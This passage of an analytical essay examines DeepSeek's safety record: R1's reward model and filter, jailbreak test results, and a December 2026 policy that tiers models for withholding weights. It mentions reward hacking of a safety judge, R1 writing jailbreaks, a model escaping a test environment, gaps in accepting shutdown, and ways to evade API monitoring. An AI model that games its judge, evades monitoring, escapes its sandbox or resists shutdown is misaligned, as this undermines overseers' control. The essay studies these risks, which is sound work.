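The first promise also covers "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which matters more to DeepSeek than to most of the other companies. The text doesn't define "appropriate". It calls for "realistic safety risk baselines" but doesn't name any danger that should stop a release. Singer contrasts this with the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under those, a company has to decide in advance which risks it won't accept and what it will do if a model poses them. Under the Chinese commitments, a company could find a serious danger in testing and still release the model with whatever safeguards it thought sufficient.

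The text sets no penalties either. But Singer thinks the promises have some influence in China because the industry ministry guides the alliance, and the alliance's earlier voluntary pledges led to regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Chinese companies could sign both sets of commitments. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the start, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 2025. DeepSeek wasn't among the new signatories. Signing might not have changed much, since Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had kept their commitments.

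### What came of the promises?

In July 2025 a network of Chinese research institutions launched an expanded version of the Chinese commitments that added sections on frontier risks (the most serious dangers from the most capable models) and international cooperation. Elmgren and colleagues describe DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round.

A reader disputed this in a comment under their article. The reader said no company had signed the new version because it was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. ITHome's report of the launch gives the first point some support, since it describes research institutions presenting the text and planning to work with signatory companies on disclosure and testing. DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest. The comment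 is the only evidence here for the disclosures, which, if they exist, would still be companies' descriptions of their own conduct.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 assessment of AI developers, gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires training data. DeepSeek had said that it used public information from the internet and data licensed from other companies. The same is true of many AI developers, and readers can learn little from it about any particular model.

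The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank behind the commitments, also tests models. In July 2025 it published safety evaluations of 15 models, two of them from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the results are anonymous. The results are therefore little help to someone choosing between DeepSeek and a competitor.

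### How DeepSeek trained R1 to be safe

DeepSeek was much more open about R1. The peer-reviewed paper on the model, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared in Nature in September 2025 and includes a long safety report. Both of the people who had spoken publicly for DeepSeek are named on it. Liang was the corresponding author, according to tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model 'Jailbreak' Risks* (2025), and Chen is listed as a contributor.

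A computer can't check whether an answer is safe as simply as it can check a sum, so DeepSeek trained a second model to judge safety. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its own guidelines. It then rewarded R1 for answers that the second model rated safe. The ratings covered R1's reasoning as well as its final reply.

DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. It had found that a model trained on it for more steps may learn to exploit the judge instead of behaving better. This may be why *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, describes R1 as not having had extensive safety training, despite the 106,000 examples.

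### Eleven rules for a filter

DeepSeek's own service adds a filter outside the model. A program checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and eleven rules to V3. V3 identifies which rules the answer breaks, and the service can then withdraw the answer.

These rules are the closest the paper comes to a written alignment target. Most of them, such as those against helping with weapons or fraud, inventing medical advice, or predicting lottery numbers, would suit any chatbot company. Two broader rules are that answers should "align with universal values" and follow "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The rules also forbid answers that deny existing regulations or teach people to bypass network restrictions.

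DeepSeek explains universal values mostly by listing what they exclude, including discrimination, hatred, violence and pornography. It doesn't say what should happen when they conflict with local policy. Suppose a student in Hangzhou asks how to read a foreign newspaper that the government blocks. Many people would consider access to news a universal value, but a helpful answer would break the rule on network restrictions and probably the one on local policies. V3 has to report every broken rule, and its instructions make no exception for answers that another rule supports, so the stricter rule presumably applies.

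### What the tests found

DeepSeek first compared R1 with four models from other companies on six public safety benchmarks. With the filter on, R1 averaged 95.0 percent, while the others scored between 92.2 and 95.3. Without it, R1's average fell to 85.9, entirely because its score on one benchmark, HarmBench, fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek gives no separate unfiltered scores for the other five, so the filter may matter more than the averages suggest.

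DeepSeek blamed the HarmBench result on copyright, because R1 would write out the lyrics of famous songs when asked. But copyright is only one of the areas HarmBench covers, so it is unlikely to explain a 65 percent failure rate by itself.

The company also wrote its own test. Its staff chose 28 subjects, from terrorism to academic cheating, and wrote 20 questions on each in Chinese. They then translated these into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, such as by asking it to play a character with no rules.

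| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers after a jailbreak | Refusals after a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
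| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

DeepSeek called both R1 without its filter and GPT-4o "relatively unsafe" on plain questions. In the main part of the paper, it described R1's own level of safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, but after a jailbreak R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, because DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters they had. V3 is a better comparison, because DeepSeek built both models on the same base and tested both without the filter. Jailbreaks worked less than half as often on V3 as on R1. Even on plain questions about harmful behaviour, such as injuring people or invading their privacy, R1 gave unsafe answers 32.5 percent of the time and V3 17.5 percent. R1's extra training in reasoning probably accounts for much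 of the difference. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also reports some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. In its experiments, R1 wrote new jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta.

DeepSeek gave a different explanation, that open models are more exposed because downloaded copies have no filter. tech360.tv repeats this and names R1 and Qwen2.5 as the most vulnerable. But Qwen2.5, which is also open, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers after a jailbreak than the closed GPT-4o. Openness lets users run R1 without a filter, but it doesn't explain why R1 is so unsafe without one.

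The filter worked well against jailbreaks, mostly by refusing to answer, but it also raised R1's refusal rate on questions asked without a jailbreak from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. DeepSeek prefers a model to give a safe answer with a warning rather than refuse, because someone who asks about an overdose may be afraid for a friend.

All these results are for R1, a model from January 2025. DeepSeek has since released V4, and R1's scores don't show how V4 behaves.

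### Running R1 without DeepSeek

The weights don't include the filter, so a clinic that downloads R1 to answer patients' questions on its own server gets the unfiltered model in the table's first row. DeepSeek advised anyone offering R1 as a service to build a similar filter, and published the eleven rules so that developers could adapt them. The clinic could delete the rule about local policies or add one about prescriptions, so whoever runs the model largely decides what it must refuse.

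It would also have to write its own list of keywords and find a model to review the suspicious conversations. DeepSeek used V3, which is as large as R1, so a small organisation might not be able to afford to run both. A smaller model would be cheaper, but DeepSeek's figures wouldn't show how well it worked.

DeepSeek published the least safety information about the smaller versions of R1, which are the easiest to run at home. It made them by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It left out the reinforcement learning stage in which R1 was rewarded for safe answers, and the safety report has no results for these smaller models.

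DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more practical. It also acknowledged that people can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

These are among the main safety objections to open weights. Liang signed the paper along with well over a hundred colleagues and may not have written its safety section, so it is better evidence that DeepSeek understood the problem than that Liang was worried about it. The leaked transcript doesn't show him raising these objections with investors eight months later.

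### Before release, or after?

DeepSeek promised in 2024 to test models before releasing them. The safety report doesn't show that it did so with R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, but the report compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February, and uses benchmark scores that DeepSeek's researchers collected in April. They may have run other tests before R1's release.

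The tests also measure whether R1 gives a safe answer, not how much harm someone could do with an unsafe one. A vague, mistaken description of a nerve agent and a working recipe each count as one unsafe answer. To assess frontier risks, a developer has to find out what the model enables people to do, for example by checking whether a beginner gets further towards a biological weapon with its help than with a search engine.

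DeepSeek may have done some of this privately. A tech360.tv article based on a September 2025 South China Morning Post story says the company had already evaluated its models for frontier risks, but it doesn't name a source, describe the tests or give any results. If the claim is true, DeepSeek took catastrophic dangers more seriously in private than Liang's public statements suggested. But outsiders can't judge whether the tests were any good, or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

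It is also unclear whether DeepSeek tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it in December 2025, less than a month after Chen said in Wuzhen that technology companies should protect human safety. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the model's documentation didn't mention any safety testing before release. The article said skipping the tests would be "extremely irresponsible", but accepted that DeepSeek might have run them and not published the results. It also said V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

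The criticism holds up even with those concessions. A developer can't know that a model is too weak to be dangerous without testing it, and a company that publishes its weights has to do that before release. If DeepSeek did test V3.2, it kept its promise about red teams but didn't publish the results where people would look for them. The 2024 commitments allow companies to explain risks in other ways, such as through service agreements, so DeepSeek may not have violated the wording of its transparency promise. But people who downloaded V3.2 still got less safety information than DeepSeek had given about R1 three months earlier.

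## When would DeepSeek withhold a model?

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its first written rule for keeping a model's weights private. DeepSeek must withhold the weights when a model matches or beats the world's best in a dangerous field, unless the company can show that the remaining risk is well below its own limit. The rule appears in a summary of DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk, or large-scale harm that a highly capable model could cause.

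The summary may have been public only briefly. The Chinese news site Guancha reported on 4 December, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), that the file had gone from DeepSeek's website, and printed screenshots of the page from before and after. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this, and DeepSeek is not known to have given a reason. The company may have been correcting the text or had second thoughts. According to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, so staff could go on applying it without a public summary, but outsiders would find it harder to notice if the company dropped a rule.

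Guancha's account, based on a copy that users had saved, is the fullest. DeepSeek began by restating its commitment to open weights and said that openness was not a risk in itself. It argued that open models speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and let organisations keep their data on their own machines. It then conceded the main safety objection, that a developer has much less control over a model once people can download and change it.

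### Four kinds of risk

DeepSeek limited the policy to four dangers:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** the model could make it easier to design, obtain, spread or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway a few people whose decisions affect many others.
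- **Loss of control:** the model's goals could drift from what people intended until nobody could control it.

Mass unemployment, which Chen Deli feared most, isn't among them.

DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Suppose a company asks an agent to collect its unpaid bills. A capability test would show whether the agent could break into a customer's bank account. A propensity test would show whether it would try this without being told to when a customer doesn't pay. A safeguard test would show whether DeepSeek's safeguards stop it.

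How a model tends to behave matters most for the risk of losing control of it, because a capable system that reliably lets people stop it is much less dangerous than one that doesn't. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, independently tested a new DeepSeek model in October 2026 and found that it had improved on earlier ones but still had gaps in accepting shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

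### Three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the best model in the world, and uses the result to place it in one of three tiers. The table combines the accounts by ITHome and Guancha.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do first | May it publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment | Yes |
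| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce the risk, and explicit approval | Yes, after testing the model without safeguards and considering a release in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis | Only if the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek has recorded internally |

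DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each risk area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. This is sensible, because an overall ranking would hide the fact that a mediocre model can still be excellent at finding flaws in software.

DeepSeek also assesses downloadable models separately from its website and API. ITHome mentions testing without safeguards only at L2, but TechNode and Guancha both report that DeepSeek does this for every model it plans to publish. The company had good reason to include this step, since its own tests had shown how much less safe R1 was without the website's filter.

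None of the accounts explains how a staged release would work. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Chinese company Z.AI did something similar with its GLM-5.3 model, warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026. Such warnings give defenders time to make repairs.

Some foreign coverage reported the L3 rule imprecisely. The Bulgarian site Actualno, in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, wrote that DeepSeek "may" stop a release, but Ifeng Tech's Chinese wording is 不得, "must not". The French site Clubic, in *Craintes sur l'IA*, wrote that DeepSeek would not deploy such a model at all until it had found a safety margin. The ban covers only the weights, so DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website.

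### What is a red line?

A red line is a level of risk that a released model must stay below. DeepSeek based its red lines on version 2.0 of a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Guancha reports that there are five red lines across the four risk areas but doesn't give their wording.

DeepSeek decides whether a model crosses a line by considering where the model would run, who might cause harm with it, and what it would enable them to do. The same ability can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. For example, a model with knowledge of dangerous viruses poses little risk in a locked laboratory where a supervisor reads every exchange, but it could help an anonymous stranger start an epidemic if it ran on their own computer.

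At L3, DeepSeek must show that the risk is below the line by a sufficient margin, much as an engineer who expects 40-tonne lorries might design a bridge to carry 60 tonnes. The engineer can measure the load at which a beam breaks, but nobody has a comparable unit for the risk of an epidemic or a runaway AI. None of the published accounts gives the size of the margin DeepSeek considers sufficient.

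Actualno reports that DeepSeek admitted the red lines rest mainly on the judgement of safety experts and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. DeepSeek could hardly have done better, since there are no records of AI catastrophes to learn from. But when the limits depend on expert judgement, a company that badly wants to publish a model may judge the risk acceptable.

### An invented example

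Suppose DeepSeek builds a model called V6 and gives it 100 test tasks in each risk area, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. This example and its scores are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Best model in the world | V6 | V6's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 45 | 60 | 62 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 70 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 48 | L1 |
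| Loss of control | 30 | 40 | 22 | L1 |

V6 is at L3 for cyberattacks, so DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis of that risk. In the analysis for its website, DeepSeek can take its safeguards into account. If a user asks V6 to break into a hospital's network, a filter can block the answer and DeepSeek can close the user's account. The published accounts give no further conditions for offering an L3 model as a service, so DeepSeek could probably offer V6 on the website if these safeguards kept the risk below the red line.

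DeepSeek treats the API as part of the same channel, although the API is harder to protect. An attacker could write a program that splits a break-in into hundreds of small requests that each look like ordinary maintenance. DeepSeek could watch for suspicious patterns or give only approved companies access to V6's hacking skills.

DeepSeek has to assume that nobody filters or monitors the use of a downloaded model. If V6 could guide a criminal with little training through a cyberattack on a hospital under those conditions, the company could hardly claim a safety margin. It would have to keep all the weights private, even though V6 is at L1 in the other three areas, because anyone who downloaded the model would also get its hacking skills.

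According to Ifeng Tech, DeepSeek could also pause the release, substitute another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability. If DeepSeek cut V6's score for cyberattacks from 62 to 40, V6 would be at L1 in every area and DeepSeek could publish it after a routine assessment.

That would be safe only if nobody who had the weights could train the ability back into V6. To check this, DeepSeek's testers would have to try retraining V6 themselves, because testing it without the filter wouldn't show whether retraining could restore the ability. No published account of the policy mentions such a requirement.

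### Thresholds that move

The tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose another DeepSeek model scores 47 for cyberattacks when the strongest open-weight model scores 45. It is at L2, and DeepSeek has to analyse it against the red lines. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 50, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and needs only a routine assessment, although it can do as much damage as before.

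The argument for this is that criminals could now download the rival's model anyway, so DeepSeek's would add little danger. But criminals don't always choose the most capable model. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reported in August 2026 that hackers linked to the Chinese state favoured DeepSeek, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more powerful. Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said the hackers liked DeepSeek's low cost and weak safeguards. The researchers had recorded no attacks that used Kimi K3, though they said they couldn't always identify which model was used. Still, their evidence is a serious problem for L1, because it suggests that a cheap model can add to the danger even when a stronger one is available.

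The argument is even weaker for loss of control. A hacker who already has a better tool gains little from a worse one. But if two companies each publish a model that resists being shut down, people have two such models to deal with, and the less capable one may still be dangerous.

Under L1, the least careful developer also sets the standard. If a rival publishes a model that crosses one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one that may cross it too. As the press describes L1, DeepSeek would not have to check whether its own model does.

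The thresholds can also become stricter. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship without releasing the weights. If other companies do the same, the strongest open-weight model will not get better at cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's next models will reach L2 sooner.

L3 has a different problem. DeepSeek may seldom reach it, because by Liang's own estimates Chinese AI is at least six months behind. Suppose the best American model becomes able in January to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and DeepSeek's model becomes able to do the same in December. By then the best American models can do more, so DeepSeek's is only at L2. Yet it is as dangerous to the public as the American model was in January, or more dangerous if anyone can download it.

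The result at L2 therefore depends on how DeepSeek uses its red lines. If it refuses to publish any model that crosses one, the moving thresholds matter much less, because they only decide which models get a close examination. The published accounts state an outright ban only for L3, although the term "red line" suggests one for any model that crosses it. For cases other than L3, Ifeng Tech reports that DeepSeek *can* pause a release if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

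The company may also struggle to tell where the frontier is. Anthropic let only selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model. If DeepSeek can't run its own tests on such a model, it has to rely on published scores or compare its own models with a weaker one. Using a weaker model for comparison would put more of DeepSeek's models at L3, which would make the policy stricter.

### The case for comparing with rivals

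Despite these problems, comparing two models is easier than setting a fixed limit. DeepSeek only has to give both models the same tests, while a fixed limit would require it to know how much ability in biology makes a model too dangerous, which experts disagree about. The comparison also lets DeepSeek spend its time on the models that would give the public something new.

Holding back a model could do harm if users switched to an equally capable one with worse safeguards. DeepSeek can reasonably consider this, as long as it checks whether its own model would be cheaper or easier to misuse than the alternative.

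Under the L3 rule, the people who want to publish a model must also show that it is safe enough, which the 2024 Chinese commitments didn't require. By testing without safeguards, DeepSeek examines a version much closer to what outsiders will run.

The policy would probably have affected R1, DeepSeek's best-known release. R1 was stronger than most open models when it came out, so it might well have been at L2 in some areas. DeepSeek would then have had to do a red-line analysis before publishing the weights.

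Clubic called the policy a real change for a company that had published nearly all its large models. According to Guancha, many Chinese developers feared that DeepSeek would stop publishing them. Guancha replied that the company was only setting safe limits on openness. The text supports that reading, since most of DeepSeek's models would probably stay below L3. But the developers had noticed an important change from 2024, when Liang promised unconditionally that DeepSeek's models would stay open. The company had now named a condition under which it would withhold one.

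### Who decides?

DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee to oversee the policy. According to Guancha, it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

The mix of members has advantages. The people who built a model know its weaknesses, and lawyers may notice risks that engineers miss. But the product team wants something to sell, and the model team has spent months on the work under review. National Business Daily also reports that the committee both supervises the policy and carries it out, so it would partly be checking its own work.

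ITHome reports that an L2 model needs "explicit approval" but doesn't specify who gives it. It could be the committee or Liang. None of the accounts specifies whether Liang could overrule the committee, but he controls the company, so the committee's members would need unusual independence to block a release he wanted.

DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it thinks this is necessary, but no published account mentions a mandatory outside review. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, pointed out in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic have outside organisations evaluate their models. He added that independent researchers can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. They can do this only once the weights are public, when it is too late to withhold them. Outsiders can influence that decision only if DeepSeek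 gives them the model before release.

The safety margin raises the same difficulty, because DeepSeek only has to document it internally. If it publishes an L3 model, the public may never learn how large the margin was, who calculated it or whether anyone disagreed. DeepSeek has fair reasons to keep some details private, since a full report on a model's skill with nerve agents would help a poisoner. But it could publish the size of the margin and the reasoning behind it without those details.

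DeepSeek has kept such findings to itself before, as with its reported frontier-risk tests of 2025. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao attribute this kind of secrecy partly to the Chinese government's caution. Such secrecy is common in China. Only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety tests, according to an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno.

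DeepSeek also has a reason not to test its models too thoroughly. If its staff spend a week trying to get a model to hack a network, they may miss an ability that a determined criminal would find in three months. The model would then get a lower score and perhaps a lower tier, which makes it easier to publish. Outside testers would be a useful check, because they don't need the model to pass.

### Before the release

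A rule about publishing weights can't prevent accidents that happen while a model is still being tested. According to Ding and Anderson, for example, Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

DeepSeek's policy does cover some of this earlier period. Guancha reports that the company assesses models at important points in training and deployment and before major updates. If a model's safety scores are worse than expected or change suddenly, staff look for the cause, and may then change the training data or method, or improve how they detect problems. These steps are useful, but they all involve continuing work on the model, and no published account mentions a result that would make DeepSeek stop training.

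Guancha compared the policy with stricter steps by American companies. OpenAI said it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

Internal use is the least clear part. Since Liang wants new models to help DeepSeek's developers first, an L3 model could be writing the company's code while the committee is still discussing whether to publish the model. The assessments at deployment may cover this, but none of the accounts describes limits on what staff can let such a model do. Liang also hopes DeepSeek's models will help build the next generation of AI. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told Global Times that if AI takes part in that work, people may have to supervise the development process as well as the finished product.

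### The government may decide first

DeepSeek published its policy while the Chinese government was becoming more worried about AI. In July 2026 the Hong Kong site Sing Tao Headline relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials were planning stricter reviews of AI companies' new models before release (*中国据报拟收紧AI模型管控 忧技术被用于网络战及生物武器*). If a review found sensitive technology, the company would have to delay the public release and limit who could use the model. In September, according to Actualno, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned that the most powerful models might evade safeguards and resist shutdown.

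In October, the commerce ministry then drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also limit the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". That month, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

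The timing suggests DeepSeek was responding at least partly to this pressure, though it may also have grown more concerned about the risks as its models improved. The L3 rule fits the ministry's draft well, because a model that matches the best in the world is also likely to count as world-leading.

*Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) pointed out in August that open releases had continued despite predictions since R1 that the government would eventually force Chinese AI companies to close their models. A month earlier, President Xi had called for China to encourage open source. The government could still restrict the few most capable models while supporting open models in general. In that case, DeepSeek might be unable to publish an L3 model abroad even if it found an ample safety margin.

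## What do the statements imply about DeepSeek's own target?

DeepSeek's leaders have said plainly that they want to build AGI, and almost as plainly that it should be cheap. They have said very little about how it should treat the people it works for, or anyone else, so their statements leave that part of DeepSeek's target open.

Suppose a landlord has an AI run a block of flats. One question is what the AI can do, such as read meters, order repairs and write to tenants. Another is whose side it takes when a tenant wants a new boiler and the landlord doesn't want to pay. A third is how it behaves, for instance whether it tells the tenant the boiler's true age if she asks. Some things must also never happen, such as gas leaking into a bedroom. A more capable AI would be better at all of this work, and also better at hiding the boiler's age from the tenant.

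| Statement | What should the AI be able to do? | Whom should it serve? | How should it behave? | What must not happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2023 | Human-like intelligence | More people, at low cost | Blank | Control by a few companies |
| Liang, 2024 | AGI | Everyone should be able to afford it | "More human-like", unexplained | Blank |
| R1 paper, 2025 | Better reasoning | Blank | Eleven rules for a filter | Harmful answers, such as help with weapons |
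| Chen, 2025 | AGI | Everyone should be able to use it | Blank | Social upheaval after mass job losses; harm to people |
| Liang to investors, 2026 | Learn at work and help build its successor | DeepSeek's developers first, then others | Blank | Blank |
| Gao, 2026 | AGI, as soon as possible | As many people as possible | Limits on open models, unspecified | Malicious misuse; unspecified risks from AI itself |
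| December 2026 policy | Blank | Blank | Its goals shouldn't drift from what people intended | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, mass manipulation, loss of control |

Few entries in the column on whom the AI should serve answer that question, because nearly all of them are about who can use the AI. People can have access to an AI that doesn't act in their interest. For example, a tenant may be able to write to her landlord's AI all day without it ever taking her side.

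The policy gives the best hint about how DeepSeek wants its models to behave. In it, DeepSeek describes loss of control as a model's goals drifting from what people intended, so a model should presumably do what people intend. But the landlord and the tenant intend different things, and the published accounts of the policy don't specify whose intentions count.

Two American companies have published long answers to this question, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises. Anthropic tells its Claude models to put broad safety first, then ethics, then the company's guidelines, and then helpfulness. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Under that ranking, a landlord who set up the AI for tenants could tell it to discuss only repairs, and a tenant couldn't override that.

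The institute found no detailed specification of this kind from DeepSeek, or from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. It doesn't count vague mission statements or brief descriptions, which may be why R1's eleven rules didn't qualify.

### AGI for its own sake

ChinaTalk concluded from the leaked transcript that the pursuit of AGI "seems inherently worthy" to Liang. Shen (2026), in *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人*, an article from a Hangzhou newspaper, compares him with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Shen writes that when someone at the investor meeting asked Liang about his goal, he mentioned only AGI, not the company's valuation or its number of users. Hassabis's slogan was to solve AI and then use AI to solve everything else, so unlike Liang, he named a use for it.

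The way Liang runs the company supports this reading. According to ChinaTalk, assigned work takes up no more than half of his employees' time, and they can spend the rest on research they choose. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a document for users, DeepSeek calls itself "a research team dedicated to exploring AGI".

But AGI is too broad to be anyone's whole aim. An AGI that always obeyed its owner and one that obeyed nobody would both be AGI, and Liang surely prefers one to the other. He also told investors that the work was useful to humanity, and perhaps he considers the benefits too obvious to list. A vaccine researcher seldom explains why disease is bad either, but people broadly agree on what a vaccine should do, and they don't agree on what an AGI should do.

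### Cheap AGI for everyone

According to ChinaTalk, the transcript also includes an expectation that China will become the world's "token factory" and push down the price of intelligence, as its manufacturers did with other goods. This fits DeepSeek's 2024 slogan about "inclusive AGI" and its promise of "technological inclusivity" in its document for users. Liang has given up revenue for this aim by cutting prices when, by his own account, customers would have paid double.

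Liang has been less committed to serving the public as users of a product. ChinaTalk reports that in 2025 DeepSeek considered closing its consumer services because it put so little effort into them, but kept them going because the users were so loyal. Together with the price cuts, this suggests that Liang puts research ahead of access, and access ahead of profit. That is a lot to infer from a few decisions, but they affected money and staff, so they are better evidence of his priorities than a slogan.

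A low price doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits, though. A translator could afford a cheap AGI, but so could her clients, who might then stop hiring her.

The December policy is compatible with this aim, because DeepSeek could withhold a model's weights and still sell cheap access to it. However, competition would no longer keep the price down.

### Chinese technological independence

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes a more political view. The subtitle of its *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* places the company among "Beijing's Latest Moves to Attain Technological Dominance". ChinaTalk is milder, saying that Liang has "somewhat settled into the national-champion role". It notes that he used phrases like "historic mission" when he told investors how China would overcome its dependence on foreign chips, but it doesn't think he wants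 to be openly part of "China, Inc."

DeepSeek probably did not begin as a state project. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) says China's leaders seemed surprised by their developers' success with R1 and later invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings. They would have been less surprised if they had planned R1. Wanning Sun, a media scholar in Sydney, examined the Waves interviews in UTS:ACRI's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* She doubted that Liang wanted to be a poster child for nation-building and thought he mainly wanted to shake up the leaders of China's own AI industry.

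Liang said DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware, which is consistent with wanting independence from foreign chips. But ChinaTalk also reports him as saying that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably foreign chips that American export rules restrict. If so, he wanted China to have its own chips eventually but would use whichever chips let him train his models sooner.

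DeepSeek's release of open weights doesn't show whether Liang's aims differ from the government's. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that open weights have so far suited both Beijing and the industry. A model that Liang wanted to publish and the government wanted to keep in China would be a better test. Even then, if DeepSeek withheld the model, outsiders would learn little about what Liang wanted, because he could hardly refuse the government.

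National independence also determines only who builds the AI and whose chips they use, so the landlord's AI could be entirely Chinese and still lie about the boiler.

### Staying below the red lines

DeepSeek's December policy could support the view that the company's only real target is to avoid catastrophe, though no well-known commentator seems to have argued this. According to ITHome, the policy's stated purpose is to identify, measure and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, and it focuses on abilities that people can use for good or harm. It is also the most specific commitment DeepSeek has published.

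There is a respectable argument for committing to nothing more. People who disagree about religion, politics and how to bring up children will all use the same downloadable model, and a developer that imposed its own values on them might do more harm than one that ruled out a few disasters and left the rest to users.

Unlike paper, a model has to answer. If a user asks whether she should leave her husband, the model's training largely determines how it responds. DeepSeek influences that answer even if it doesn't describe the behaviour it wants, but without a description, its influence is harder for outsiders to check.

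The red lines also don't establish what DeepSeek is working towards. A model that refused every request would stay below all of them, and Liang obviously isn't trying to build that. He may want AGI for its own sake, want it to be cheap, be glad that it is Chinese and accept some limits on it, but none of those positions specifies how it should behave.

### Who decides how a model behaves?

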